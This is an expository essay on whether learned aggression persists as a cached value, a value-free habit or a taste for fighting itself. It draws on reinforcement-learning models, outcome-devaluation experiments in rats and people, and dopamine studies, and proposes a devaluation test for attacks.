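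A third option that is worse than attacking can make the trap harder to escape. If the animal sometimes flees and goes hungry, its average reward falls, and attacking looks better than average. Because the animal attacks at nearly every encounter, its preference for attacking grows at almost full speed. Sharing looks better still, but the animal hardly ever shares, so that preference grows slowly. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. In their example, three actions are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner initially chooses them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. An ordinary policy-gradient learner moves toward an inferior action and takes more than 7,000 updates to escape. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a learner with a bad start spends about eight million updates near an inferior action.

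The researchers chose these starting points to show the problem at its worst, and designers have ways around it. Many add a reward for varied behaviour. Mei and Osband instead shrink the updates from rare actions with worse-than-average results, and their learner escapes the same starting point much faster. How long a stored tendency to attack lasts therefore depends partly on the designer's choice of update rule. These figures can't tell us how long an animal's aggression would last, because no designer chose the animal's update rule.

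### New rivals

So far the learner has stored a single value for attacking any rival. It attacks a newcomer on sight because the value it learned from other rivals applies at once. But it also unlearns quickly when food becomes worthless, because it needs eleven attacks in total to bring the value below zero, however many rivals there are. If it stored a separate value for each of twenty rivals, it would need eleven attacks on each, or 220.

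Storing a single value for each action can also keep aggression going when rivals differ. Suppose food is plentiful, and sharing yields 3 with half of the rivals but −1 with the other half, who bite. Sharing is worth 1 on average and attacking is worth 2, so the learner attacks them all, including those that would have shared. Sutton and Barto describe a similar problem with slot machines that pay out differently and show different colours. A player who notes the colour can learn the best action for each machine, rather than only what works on average. An animal that could recognise the peaceful rivals could learn to share with them, but it would have to risk sharing first.

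Learners that use neural networks fall somewhere in between, because what they learn about one rival also changes their values or tendencies for rivals that look similar. This can help or hurt. Mei and Osband construct a case in which their method gets stuck because two situations share the same parameters but need opposite changes. In their test on an image-recognition task with a neural network, however, the method still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary one.

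A drawback of separate values is that the learner updates each one only when it meets that rival. An animal that has stopped attacking its neighbours, after many charges for berries it didn't want, may still have the old value of 2 stored for a rival it hasn't met during that time. When that rival turns up again, the animal will attack.

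## Habit, cached value and aggression wanted for its own sake

An observer who saw that attack might well conclude that the animal has come to like fighting. Written out, the reasoning goes something like this:

1. Rewards make an animal attack more often.
2. Through repetition, the animal stores what it has learned, and no longer needs to have the reward in mind when it attacks.
3. The attacks continue after the reward has become worthless to the animal.
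4. Therefore, the animal values attacking for its own sake.

The premises are plausible enough. The thirsty rats that earned water by attacking are an example of reward reinforcing aggression, and a cached value or a habit would store what was learned. On persistence, Melnikoff and colleagues point out that extensively trained animals keep performing other tasks after the outcome is devalued.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, even if all the premises are true. The Q-learner that faced worthless food is a counterexample. It had learned to attack from rewards, had stored the result, and attacked eleven more times after the food became worthless. The only part of its reward tied to fighting was a penalty for injury, so it can't have valued attacking for its own sake.

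We know this about the Q-learner only because we wrote down its rewards, which we can't do for an animal. The argument would work for an animal only if nothing except a liking for attack could have kept the attacks going, and at least four other things could have.

### Five states behind the same attack

The animal may have a cached value for attacking, learned from past rewards and not updated since those rewards lost their value. It then values attacking because of those past rewards rather than for its own sake.

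It may instead have a value-free habit, the kind that forms by repetition alone and involves no estimate of what charging is worth.

Attacking, or something that accompanies it, may also have become a conditioned reinforcer, an event that is rewarding because it has been associated with another reward. If rivals have always fled just before meals, the flight of a rival may become rewarding. A conditioned reinforcer is close to what reinforcement learning calls a cached value. In the earlier example, the clear patch acted as a conditioned reinforcer when its stored value briefly kept up the value of charging for worthless berries. However, a reinforcing event can teach the animal any action that produces it, whereas a value stored for charging when a rival is present directly favours only that charge.

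Or attack may be a primary reward, which means that it produces the reward signal even without food. Of these states, this is the only one in which the argument's conclusion is plainly true. But an animal that enjoys fighting may have been disposed to enjoy it all along, even if it first fought when it began attacking rivals to get berries. The food training would then have introduced it to fighting without making fighting rewarding.

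Finally, the animal's beliefs may have changed. If rivals bit it during years of fights over food, it may now attack to prevent the bites it expects. This is goal-directed aggression with a new goal, and making the berries worthless wouldn't reduce it.

A belief can also fail to change when it should. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* describes simulated learners that sort their experiences into separate contexts and don't apply what they learn in one context to another. Such a learner can keep working for a devalued outcome by planning alone, with no habit or cached value. Similarly, an animal that got sick of berries in a cage might still plan to get them at the patch.

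The predictions below assume that the attacks bring nothing else of use, such as a mate or a quiet night.

| State | Food becomes worthless | Attacks go on bringing no food | A new action gives a chance to attack | Attacking has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | Attacks continue at first | Attacks decline as the stored value falls | Animal may learn it while the stored value is high | Animal accepts it until the stored value falls |
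| Value-free habit | Attacks continue | Lack of food does not weaken the habit, but doing something else does | Animal does not learn it | Cost does not weaken the habit, but may lead a planner to override it |
| Conditioned reinforcer | Attacks usually continue at first | Attacks decline as the association with food fades | Animal learns it, then gradually drops it | Animal accepts modest costs for a while |
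| Primary reward | Attacks continue, perhaps less often | Attacks continue | Animal learns it and keeps it up | Animal accepts costs up to what the attack is worth to it |
| Expecting hostility | Attacks continue | Attacks continue until the animal learns that the rival is harmless | Animal learns it if striking first seems safest, but may prefer an escape route | Animal accepts costs smaller than the harm it expects |

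Outcome devaluation hardly distinguishes habit, cached value and aggression wanted for its own sake, because the attacks continue at first in all three. It works well for testing whether an animal is attacking for food, but not for testing whether it likes to attack.

Teaching the animal a new action is more informative. If it learns to press a lever that brings a rival within reach, a value-free habit can't fully explain the behavior, because the animal has never pressed the lever before. The pigeons that worked a second key to get at a target met this test, although they were on an intermittent food schedule at the time.

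A short test could still wrongly suggest that attack is a primary reward. The Q-learner stored a value of 2 for attacking. If it learned that pressing a lever brought a rival, and passed that value back to the lever, it would at first accept almost any penalty below 2 for a press. After four attacks for worthless food, the stored value falls to 0.97, and a press with a penalty of 1 is no longer worthwhile. To show that attack is a primary reward, an experimenter would therefore have to keep food out of the experiment for a long time and check that the animal still accepted the penalty for pressing.

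### A habit without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, turned the older idea of habit into a model that can be simulated. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, sets out its equations in a simplified form with one kind of reward. The habit part has a strength H for each action in each situation, and updates it after every choice:

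H ← H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the animal has just taken the action and 0 if it hasn't, and α is the learning rate of the habit. The difference a − H is the action prediction error, which measures how far the animal's action departed from the habit system's prediction. With α = 0.1 and a starting strength of zero, ten charges in a row bring the habit strength for charging to 0.65 and twenty bring it to 0.88. Reward doesn't appear in the equation, so a charge strengthens the habit by the same amount whether the animal gets a meal or gets bitten.

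The second part of the model is a goal-directed controller, which learns what each action leads to. In the original version, it tracks different kinds of reward separately, so a change in hunger can change the value of actions that produce food.

An arbiter then combines the two. For each action it computes a drive:

D = w × βₕ × H + (1 − w) × β_g × Q

Q is the value from the goal-directed controller, and the two β terms set how strongly habit and value count. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is habit's share of control. The model converts drives into probabilities with the same kind of rule that a policy-gradient learner uses, so the animal takes actions with a higher drive more often.

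The arbiter gives habit more weight when habit strengths differ a lot between actions, and less when goal-directed values differ a lot. At the berry patch, charging was worth 7 to the hungry animal and leaving the rival alone was worth 2. To the full animal, charging is worth −1 and leaving the rival alone is worth 0. The gap between the values has shrunk from 5 to 1, so the arbiter tends to give habit more weight just when charging is no longer worthwhile.

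Some invented numbers show how long the charging could last. Suppose that the animal has always charged, that w stays at 0.5, and that a full habit strength of 1 counts for as much as 5 units of value. The full animal's drive to charge is then 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, against 0 for leaving the rival alone, so it charges 88% of the time. Each time it leaves the rival alone, the habit weakens and it becomes more likely to do so again. With average updates and α = 0.1, its charging rate falls to 50% after about 50 encounters and eventually settles at about 6%.

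If habit strength counts for 8 units instead, the animal starts by charging 97% of the time and settles at about 96%, because it leaves the rival alone too rarely for the habit to weaken much. It keeps charging even though its goal-directed controller correctly values each charge at −1 throughout. The Q-learner stopped for good after eleven attacks. An aggressive habit of this kind could therefore outlast any cached value, in an animal that gains nothing from attacking and expects to lose by it.

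### What the habit model explains

Miller and colleagues apply the model to several findings that cached value explains less easily. For example, animals and people tend to repeat their previous choices in tasks with many successive choices. Cached value can explain this repetition only by the reward a choice brought, but in the habit model, making any choice increases the chance of making it again.

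The reward schedule also matters, since animals form habits more readily when a reward becomes available after an unpredictable delay than when a certain number of responses earns it. With a delay, responding twice as often brings little extra reward, so the goal-directed values of responding often and responding rarely are similar, and the arbiter relies on habit. If berries ripen slowly, an animal that charges at every passing rival may eat hardly more than one that charges at half of them, so charging could become habitual faster.

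Miller and colleagues also point out that well-trained animals are slow to stop acting when an experimenter breaks the link between action and reward, for example by giving the food whether or not the animal acts. According to Collingwood, they argue that a model-free learner should discover that doing nothing is now the better option, and switch. This seems to assume that the learner tries doing nothing. A greedy Q-learner that never tries it won't discover that it is better, just as the one that never shared missed the plentiful food. The finding is therefore a problem for cached value only if the animal explores enough to find out.

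Studies of people also provide more direct evidence. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* varied how often participants made a response separately from how valuable it was. More frequent choices produced stronger habits, and these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* fitted computational models to people's action sequences and likewise found that habits grew through repetition alone. However, neither study involved fighting, and the responses had far less serious consequences for participants than an attack would.

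### Dopamine signals for actions

If the brain learns habits from action prediction errors, some brain signal should behave like a − H. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for such a signal in mice. Thirsty mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in choosing actions.

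In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward, as the usual theory predicts. In the tail of the striatum it followed movement, and the response shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound. The response was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement produced a larger response again. A reward that was bigger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the response. These results fit a dopamine signal in the tail for how unexpected the action was.

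The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a particular choice. The mice came to favour that choice over the session, but the stimulation did not prompt it immediately, so it seems to have worked through learning. In a separate test, the mice neither sought nor avoided the place where they received the stimulation. Dopamine release can therefore strengthen a response without any sign that the animal likes the stimulation, a possibility the argument about aggression does not account for.

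But something has to make an animal repeat an action before it can become a habit. When Greenstreet and colleagues simulated a learner that had only action prediction errors, it never learned the task and kept choosing at random. A learner with both kinds of error did better than one with reward prediction errors alone. The mice showed a similar order. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training, but the effect became consistent once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. At the berry patch, the reward of the berries would have to start the charging, and the habit could take over later.

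Other laboratories found that dopamine in this region responds to threats such as loud noises and puffs of air, and proposed instead that it signals errors in predicting threat. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice, and suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals. The distinction may not matter much for a choice between two water ports, but it would for aggression, because a rival is both a threat and a cue for a practised action. A burst of dopamine during a charge could reflect either.

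*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another, dopamine in other parts of the striatum tracked errors in those predictions too. Planning relies on this kind of learning, so a dopamine signal that does not depend on reward is not necessarily a signal for habit. Tests like the white noise and the repeated choices are needed to show that the signal concerns actions.

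Collingwood reanalysed the mouse recordings with a model that follows dopamine continuously within each trial and also found that action prediction errors matched the signal in the tail better than reward prediction errors did. This support is useful but not entirely independent, because Collingwood's supervisor, Rafal Bogacz, had proposed one of the original theories of action prediction errors.

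### Expecting hostility

A person who expects to be attacked may keep attacking for reasons unrelated to habit or pleasure. Buades-Rotger, Smeijers and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive and psychopathic traits are linked to the acquisition of stable but imprecise hostile expectations*, studied how people learn such expectations. In their online task, participants faced one of two men, who had his hands behind his back, and they had a second to decide whether to shoot him. The man then drew either a gun or a phone. He shot participants who had held fire if he drew a gun, and a policeman in the background shot those who had fired if he drew a phone.

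One man drew a gun 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swapped these rates five times in 160 trials. In the "high threat" blocks, participants also lost points for mistakes, and they believed the points were worth money.

Participants shot the more dangerous man about 60% of the time under high threat and 55% under low threat. They shot the other man, who usually had a phone, just over half the time in both conditions. This is weak learning, although the frequent swaps made the task hard.

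The model that fitted these choices best had two levels, one for whether the man would draw a gun this time and one for how often he tended to. It fitted better than a simpler rule that corrects a single estimate by a fixed share of each error. The researchers compared estimates of how 188 participants learned with their questionnaire answers. Under high threat, people who described themselves as more aggressive expected a gun more strongly, but their expectations were less certain and slower to change when the men swapped over. Under low threat, the researchers found no such links.

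Someone who learns in this way could keep attacking long after other people had become harmless. In the task, that would be a reasonable choice given a mistaken belief. Convincing evidence that the other man is unarmed should stop this person from shooting, but it would not change a desire to shoot people for its own sake.

The participants in Buades-Rotger and colleagues' study were mostly students, and 69% were women. Among the men alone, the links with aggressiveness were not statistically significant. Participants reported their own aggressiveness and were tested only once. The study can't show whether hostile expectations make people aggressive, or whether aggressive people provoke enough hostility to learn to expect it. It also didn't follow anyone beyond the task, so we don't know how long these expectations would last in ordinary life.

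### A retired enforcer and a bully who pays

A man spent twenty years collecting debts for a gang by threatening people. He now lives on his savings, but when a neighbour is late returning a ladder, he threatens the neighbour too. This may be a habit rather than a sign that he has come to enjoy threatening people.

The first question is whether threats still get him what he wants. He no longer gets a wage for threatening people, but the neighbour probably brings the ladder back. If so, he may be as goal-directed as he ever was. If the neighbours start to laugh at him instead, and he gives up after a few weeks, he was probably acting on a cached value. A habit is more likely if he goes on snapping at anyone who owes him something, regrets it each time and never goes looking for debtors. He may also believe, perhaps correctly, that people will cheat him unless he frightens them, or that old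 enemies are still after him.

Self-image is harder to classify. In the volume that Melnikoff and colleagues edited, Verplanken and Sui asked people to rate 80 behaviours for how habitual they were and how far they reflected their true selves. The two ratings were more closely linked when people also considered which values the behaviour served. This suggests that habits can become part of how people see themselves, particularly when people connect those habits with something they care about. The enforcer might threaten his neighbour to keep seeing himself as a man nobody crosses. The threat would then be a means again, with his self-image as the outcome, and no change in his income would have devalued that outcome.

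A bully might give a classmate part of his own lunch money every day to bring a smaller child behind the school. Paying is a new action he takes to get the chance to bully, so a value-free habit of hitting can't explain why he started. If he is still paying after a year and has gained nothing but the chance to bully, a cached value is also an unlikely explanation.

But he may have gained a good deal. Other children may laugh or do as he tells them, and he may think they would turn on him if he stopped. His willingness to give something up to bully shows that he wants something bullying brings. To find out whether he wants the bullying itself, we would have to see whether he still gave something up when he had no audience and his standing wasn't at risk.

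Even then, he might want the smaller child's obedience rather than the child's pain. Anderson and Bushman's distinction between immediate and ultimate goals can separate these cases. If he would be just as happy for the child to obey without being hurt, hurting is a means. If he would reject that outcome and give something up to hurt the child anyway, he wants to inflict pain for its own sake.

### Functional autonomy

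In 1937, the American psychologist Gordon Allport defended a general version of the argument's conclusion, which he called functional autonomy. He held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but become independent of them. One of his examples was a man who first went to sea to earn a living, later became a wealthy banker, and still longed for the sea. By the same reasoning, someone who first fought for money could still want to fight when money no longer mattered.

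A cached value would not be enough to explain wanting something for its own sake, because it is still an estimate of the old payoff and experience corrects it. A value-free habit would not be enough either, because it would only repeat what the banker did as a sailor, and his longing might lead him to buy a boat, which he had never done. A changed belief could send him back to sea, but in pursuit of some other goal. A conditioned reinforcer comes closest among the learned states, but it gets its value from the wage and should lose that value when the wage stops coming.

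Allport's claim therefore needs aggression to be rewarding in its own right, as a primary reward is, and it also needs learning to have made it so. The Q-learning rule has no step that could do this. Learning changes the stored value Q and leaves the reward r as it was. Anyone who wants to defend functional autonomy within reinforcement learning has to add a process that changes what the learner finds rewarding. (Allport later described a lesser kind of functional autonomy that covers routines and other repetitive behaviour. A habit would be enough for that, but a habit is not a motive to fight.)

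Another, simpler explanation of his example is that the man first went to sea for the wage but liked it from that first voyage. An experimenter could test which explanation fits aggression by giving two groups of animals the same number of fights and the same amount of food, but letting only one group earn the food by fighting. After a long period in which fighting brings neither group food, both get a lever that brings a rival. If the animals simply like fighting, the two groups should press about equally. If earning food made the animals want fighting for itself, the group that earned food by fighting should press more, and keep doing so.

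## Outcome devaluation: testing whether an action still depends on its payoff

Before looking for a lasting taste for fighting, an experimenter would want to know whether the animals were still attacking to get food. The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the food worthless to the animal and checks whether it still works for it. Psychologists developed the procedure with rats pressing levers, and most of its steps are meant to rule out other reasons why a rat might stop or keep pressing.

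### The procedure

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, according to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The experimenters then removed the lever and repeatedly made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until the rats refused it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced food, and the experimental group pressed it less than the control group.

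The lever was absent when the rats fell ill, so they could not learn to associate pressing with feeling sick. The control rats had also been ill and lost their taste for one of the foods, so illness alone can't explain why the experimental rats pressed less.

The test had to take place without food. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat could have pressed out of habit, tasted the revolting food and stopped, which a model-free learner can do. Without pellets, a rat could hold back only by combining two things it had learned separately: that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad.

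Adams and Dickinson then let the rats earn food again, which confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. This check matters most when a rat has not slowed down in the test without food. If it also keeps pressing once the pellets return, the devaluation may have failed. If it soon slows down, the food had lost its value and the rat had pressed anyway. Slowing down at this stage isn't evidence of planning, however, because the revolting food could be punishing a habit, as Nelson (2006) points out in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*.

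Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill before the test. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats had free access for an hour to the food they had worked for on one day and to ordinary laboratory chow on another. After each session, they had access to the lever for three minutes, but pressing it delivered no food. Because the rats could fill up on both days, a difference in pressing should reflect the particular food they had eaten rather than a full stomach.

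Reducing an animal's overall hunger works less well. A rat that is less hungry than usual doesn't press less in a test without food unless it has already eaten the food it pressed for while less hungry. It seems to need to eat the food in that state to learn that the food is worth less to it. So the animal that arrives full at the berry patch for the first time could still be planning, because it could expect charging to bring berries and still value them as highly as it did when it was hungry.

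### What long training does

Nelson's thesis also describes experiments in which Adams (1982) varied the amount of training. Some rats earned 100 rewards, one for each press, and others earned 500. Adams then gave half of each group an aversion to the food. In a test without food, the aversion reduced pressing in the 100-reward group but made no difference in the 500-reward group. When the food came back, the rats with the aversion pressed less than those without it in both groups, so the 500-reward rats had learned to dislike the food but had still pressed for it in the earlier test.

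The long-trained rats had both pressed more and eaten more pellets. To separate the two, Adams trained other rats to press about 500 times for only 100 rewards. Rats that did this in two days remained sensitive to the food's value, while rats that did it over ten days did not. So 500 presses alone were not enough to make a habit, and how the training was spaced seems to have mattered.

In a further experiment, every rat earned 50 rewards and then moved to a schedule that rewarded about one press in ten. One group earned 50 more rewards in a single session and remained sensitive to devaluation of the food. A second group earned 450 more over nine sessions and became insensitive. A third group received free food for nine sessions with the levers withdrawn, then made about 500 presses for its last 50 rewards. It had pressed about as often as the first group, but devaluing the food did not affect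 its pressing.

This is hard to reconcile with Miller and colleagues' theory that repetition alone builds habits, since two groups that pressed the same number of times behaved differently. The free food may have weakened the rats' belief that food depended on pressing. If so, an animal that often finds berries when no rival is around might stop connecting charging with getting berries, even if it has not charged often.

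Experimenters can also test that belief directly by changing what the action does. Dickinson and colleagues (1998) trained rats on two levers that both produced pellets. They then added a sugar solution that arrived without any pressing, but was delayed if the rat pressed one of the levers. Rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned to press that lever less, but rats that had earned 360 on each did not.

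### When acting more often brings more food

All attempts before 1981 to show a devaluation effect in lever-pressing rats failed. Perez and Dickinson attribute this to the reward schedule. The earlier experimenters used interval schedules, on which food becomes available again only after some time has passed. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which each press has the same chance of producing food.

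Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared ratio and interval schedules in 1983. They matched some ratio-trained rats to interval-trained rats for the chance that a press would earn a reward, and matched others for the time between rewards. Either way, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained rats. After initial training, the rats had only two sessions on their schedule, earning 30 rewards in each. An interval schedule can therefore produce an apparent habit with far less training than the 500 rewards that Adams used.

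Perez and Dickinson propose that the animal keeps track of how often it has recently acted and how often food has come, and learns that its action produces food when the two rise and fall together. On a ratio schedule, the reward rate is Y = nB, where B is the number of presses per minute and n is the chance that a press earns food. On an interval schedule, it is roughly Y = B/(tB + a), where t is the average wait for food and a is a constant that depends on the conditions. For example, if n = 0.1, t = 1 minute and a = 1, going from 10 to 20 presses a minute doubles the reward rate on the ratio schedule, from 1 to 2 a minute, but raises it only from 0.91 to 0.95 on the interval schedule, a change a rat would hardly notice.

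Long training could have a similar effect on any schedule. Once a rat presses at a steady rate, its pressing no longer varies enough to show it that more pressing brings more food. Nelson found that rats became insensitive to devaluation as their pressing became stable. Changing the schedule or the size of the reward disrupted the pressing, and the rats then appeared sensitive again despite their long training.

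A choice between two actions also seems to keep an animal goal-directed. Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on interval schedules with two levers that produced different foods, and the rats remained sensitive to devaluation. Rats that had matched training on one lever and received the other food for free were insensitive. But having a choice doesn't always keep behavior goal-directed. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press one of two levers depending on a cue. After devaluation, they still chose the correct lever and pressed it as much as control rats did. Their pressing fell only when food was delivered again.

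A rival at a berry patch is also a cue, and *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which a cue prompts lever pressing. Rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions, in which pressing had earned food about 1,054 times, devaluing the food still reduced their pressing. Without such a cue, about 360 rewards can be enough to produce a habit.

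Only about half of the tones in those sessions brought food, so the food was unpredictable. Bouton's group found that rats formed a habit when they earned food in every tone, but stayed goal-directed when they earned it in half of the tones. Bouton suggests that an animal stops attending to what it is doing once the reward becomes predictable. By that reasoning, an animal whose charges win it berries half the time should stay goal-directed for longer than one whose rivals always run.

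This may not hold for every cue. When the cue was a lever sliding into the cage, rats formed a habit whether or not the reward was predictable. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats trained with this cue were sensitive to the food's value after one session but rapidly lost that sensitivity. The lever's arrival may be harder to ignore than a tone. A rival's arrival probably is too, so an uncertain reward might do little to keep attacks goal-directed.

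### Damage to the striatum

Brain lesions provide evidence that separate processes support habits and goal-directed actions. As Nelson reports, Yin and colleagues (2004) damaged either the outer or the inner part of the upper striatum (the dorsolateral or dorsomedial striatum) before training rats on an interval schedule. The training was long enough to make pressing insensitive to devaluation in undamaged rats. Rats with dorsolateral damage still pressed less once the food was worthless, while rats with dorsomedial damage kept pressing.

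In other experiments, damage towards the back of the dorsomedial striatum, whether before or after training, made rats insensitive both to the food's value and to whether pressing still produced it. Losing this area therefore leaves a rat more dependent on habit, while losing the other leaves it more dependent on planning. These opposite effects are much harder to explain if habit is simply what remains when an animal plans badly.

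Well-trained rats also seem to keep the knowledge needed for planning. Coutureau and Killcross temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain, in rats with long training. The rats became sensitive to the food's worth again. Bouton likewise reports that a change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can restore goal-directed pressing. If practised aggression works the same way, an animal that charges on a full stomach may still know that charging is a way to get berries.

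### Control by the less uncertain system

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain follows whichever system is less uncertain, which could explain why control passes from planning to cached values with practice. Early on, planning should control behavior. With experience, the cached values become more precise. The information used for planning also improves, but each tree search introduces errors that practice does not remove.

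Some invented figures show how this could work for aggression. Suppose that after *n* charges the cached value has a variance, a measure of its uncertainty, of 16/*n*. The planner's variance is 1/*n* + 0.25, where the 0.25 comes from errors in the search. After 10 charges the variances are 1.6 and 0.35, so the animal acts on the planner's estimate. The variances are equal after 60 charges. After 200 they are 0.08 and about 0.26, so the animal acts on its cached value.

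If the berries then become worthless, neither the cached value nor its apparent precision changes, so the animal still charges. The theory therefore predicts that devaluation will stop recently learned attacks but not, at first, long-practised ones. An attack should take longer to become habitual if it is only a step from the meal, because a shorter search introduces less error. If that error is 0.05 instead of 0.25, the switch to habit comes after 300 charges instead of 60. Unpredictable rivals should also delay the switch if they make the cached value less precise.

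The schedule experiments are hard for theories of this kind to explain. Dickinson and colleagues trained rats on ratio or interval schedules with the same chance of reward per press, and only the interval-trained rats became insensitive to devaluation. Perez and Dickinson conclude that reward probability, which is central to reinforcement learning accounts of planning, is unlikely to be the main determinant of goal-directed control. Uncertainty may still play a part, but it would have to depend on more than how often a press is rewarded.

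### When long training makes no difference

Some rats don't form habits even after long training on one lever. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control, if anything, appeared to grow with training. Colwill and Rescorla had earlier trained rats on two actions for different lengths of time and found both actions equally sensitive to devaluation. In a later study, they found that extra training increased sensitivity.

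The evidence in humans is weaker still. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people trained for three days to press keys for snacks were less sensitive to devaluation than people trained for one day. That was the only such demonstration when *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits by long training.

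In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised responding to each signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students they would get no more shocks there. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and longer practice did not reliably change this pattern.

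The next attempt used unpleasant noises instead of shocks, with 72 participants who practised each signal 4, 48 or 96 times. Removing one earpiece reduced responses on that side by 79%. People who had practised 96 times were, if anything, more sensitive to this change than those who had practised 48 times. In a third task, 43 participants earned coins by responding to pictures, some seen 32 times and others 160. They then learned that a "stock market crash" had made some of the coins worthless, and had one second to respond to each picture. The extra practice again did not produce stronger habits. The last two attempts repeated the snack experiment and did not reproduce its result.

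These are short training periods compared with years of bullying or robbery, and the participants knew exactly which outcomes had become worthless. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that such tests are too obvious, and the training usually too short, to reveal habits. It also compared six laboratory tasks and found no evidence that their measures of habit overlapped, or that any of them was associated with self-reported everyday habits. So the failures don't show that people lack habits, but they make it risky to assume that someone with a long record of profitable violence must have one.

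A later study across several laboratories, by Pool and colleagues (2021), may explain part of the confusion. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, report that about a third of its participants responded much more for the food that was still valuable. About two thirds were insensitive to the devaluation, responding roughly equally for both foods. The group average still suggested goal-directed control, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would have missed most of the insensitive participants. People with more worry and discontent became insensitive much faster.

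### What a failed test means

If an animal keeps attacking after the food it earns has become worthless, it has failed the test of goal-directed action, but that doesn't prove the attacking is a habit. Watson and colleagues point out that an animal may be confused, may not yet have learned what its action produces, or may be trying things out because the usual reward has disappeared. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats that were insensitive to devaluation at the start of training, before they had practised enough for habit to be a likely explanation.

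A habit shows up as no difference between two groups, but small experiments often miss real differences, so a goal-directed action can look like a habit. With eight animals in each group, a standard statistical test at the 5% level would miss a fairly large effect of 0.8 standard deviations about two times in three. A long devaluation test can also hide a difference. Without food, all of the animals gradually stop responding, so a difference that is clear in the first few minutes may be hard to see in the total number of responses.

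Even a genuine failure on a devaluation test may come from weak planning rather than a strong habit, as the coin experiments by Gillan and colleagues suggested. In the first experiment, most participants either largely stopped responding for worthless coins while still responding for valuable ones, or responded about equally for both. Participants as a whole understood which coins were worthless. Given four seconds to grab coins from a display of ten of each kind, they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones. Their performance on this task had no detectable relation to whether they had stopped responding for the worthless coins.

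Gillan and colleagues then divided the participants by how sensitive they had been to devaluation. The less sensitive half had shown no sign of model-based learning during training. De Wit and colleagues likewise think that people with compulsive disorders fail devaluation tests because their goal-directed control is weak, rather than because their habits are overactive. A violent offender who failed such a test might therefore be someone who rarely thinks ahead about anything, rather than someone with an unusually strong habit of violence.

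### A devaluation test for attack

The rats and people in these experiments pressed levers, pedals and keys, tasks that involved no aggression. Applying the same test to attacks takes more care, because hunger, fear and the rival's behaviour can all change how much an animal fights.

An experimenter could train rats to lunge at a rival for grain pellets and to press a lever for sugar pellets, with the foods swapped for half the rats. A clear barrier would stop the rival from biting back. Each rat eats its fill of grain before one test and of sugar before another. Neither action produces food during the tests. If a rat that lunges for grain makes 12 lunges after eating sugar but only 4 after eating grain, and its lever pressing shows the opposite pattern, it is probably attacking to get grain. If a full stomach only makes it calmer, its lunges should fall by about the same amount in both tests.

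A missing reward can itself provoke attacks, as it did in Azrin and colleagues' pigeons, and this could also produce a misleading result. A rat that still wants grain may lunge out of frustration more than a rat full of grain does. The difference between the tests would then look like goal-directed attack even if the rat was not lunging to get food.

The first lunge in each test is useful because the rat makes it before finding out that the grain has stopped. A comparison group that gets the same food without having to lunge for it would also help, as it would with the pigeons. Suppose the trained rats' lunges fall from 12 to 8 when their food becomes worthless. If the comparison rats lunge 8 times in both tests, the trained rats have lost all of the extra aggression their training produced, even though their lunges fell by only a third.

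The experimenter could use illness instead of satiety, but should cause it well away from the rival and the fighting cage. Otherwise the rats might connect the rival with feeling sick, and avoid or attack it for that reason. The rats would also need time to recover, since a rat that still feels ill may not fight at all.

Kosaki and Dickinson's rats showed that training two actions can keep an action goal-directed when the same action trained alone would become insensitive to devaluation. The two-action experiment is therefore a good way to show that rats can attack as a means to food, but it is poorly suited to testing whether long practice turns such attacks into a habit. To test that, the experimenter should train only the attack and give the second food for free, as Adams and Dickinson did with the lever. Some rats would have short training and others long training, with equal amounts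 of food overall.

### Why status is harder to devalue

Many fights are over rank rather than food. An experimenter can feed a rat grain until it wants no more, but there is no obvious way to sate it with status. Raising its rank before the test would also change how its rivals treat it. And rank may bring food, mates and safety from attack, so making one of these worthless would still leave the animal reason to fight for the others.

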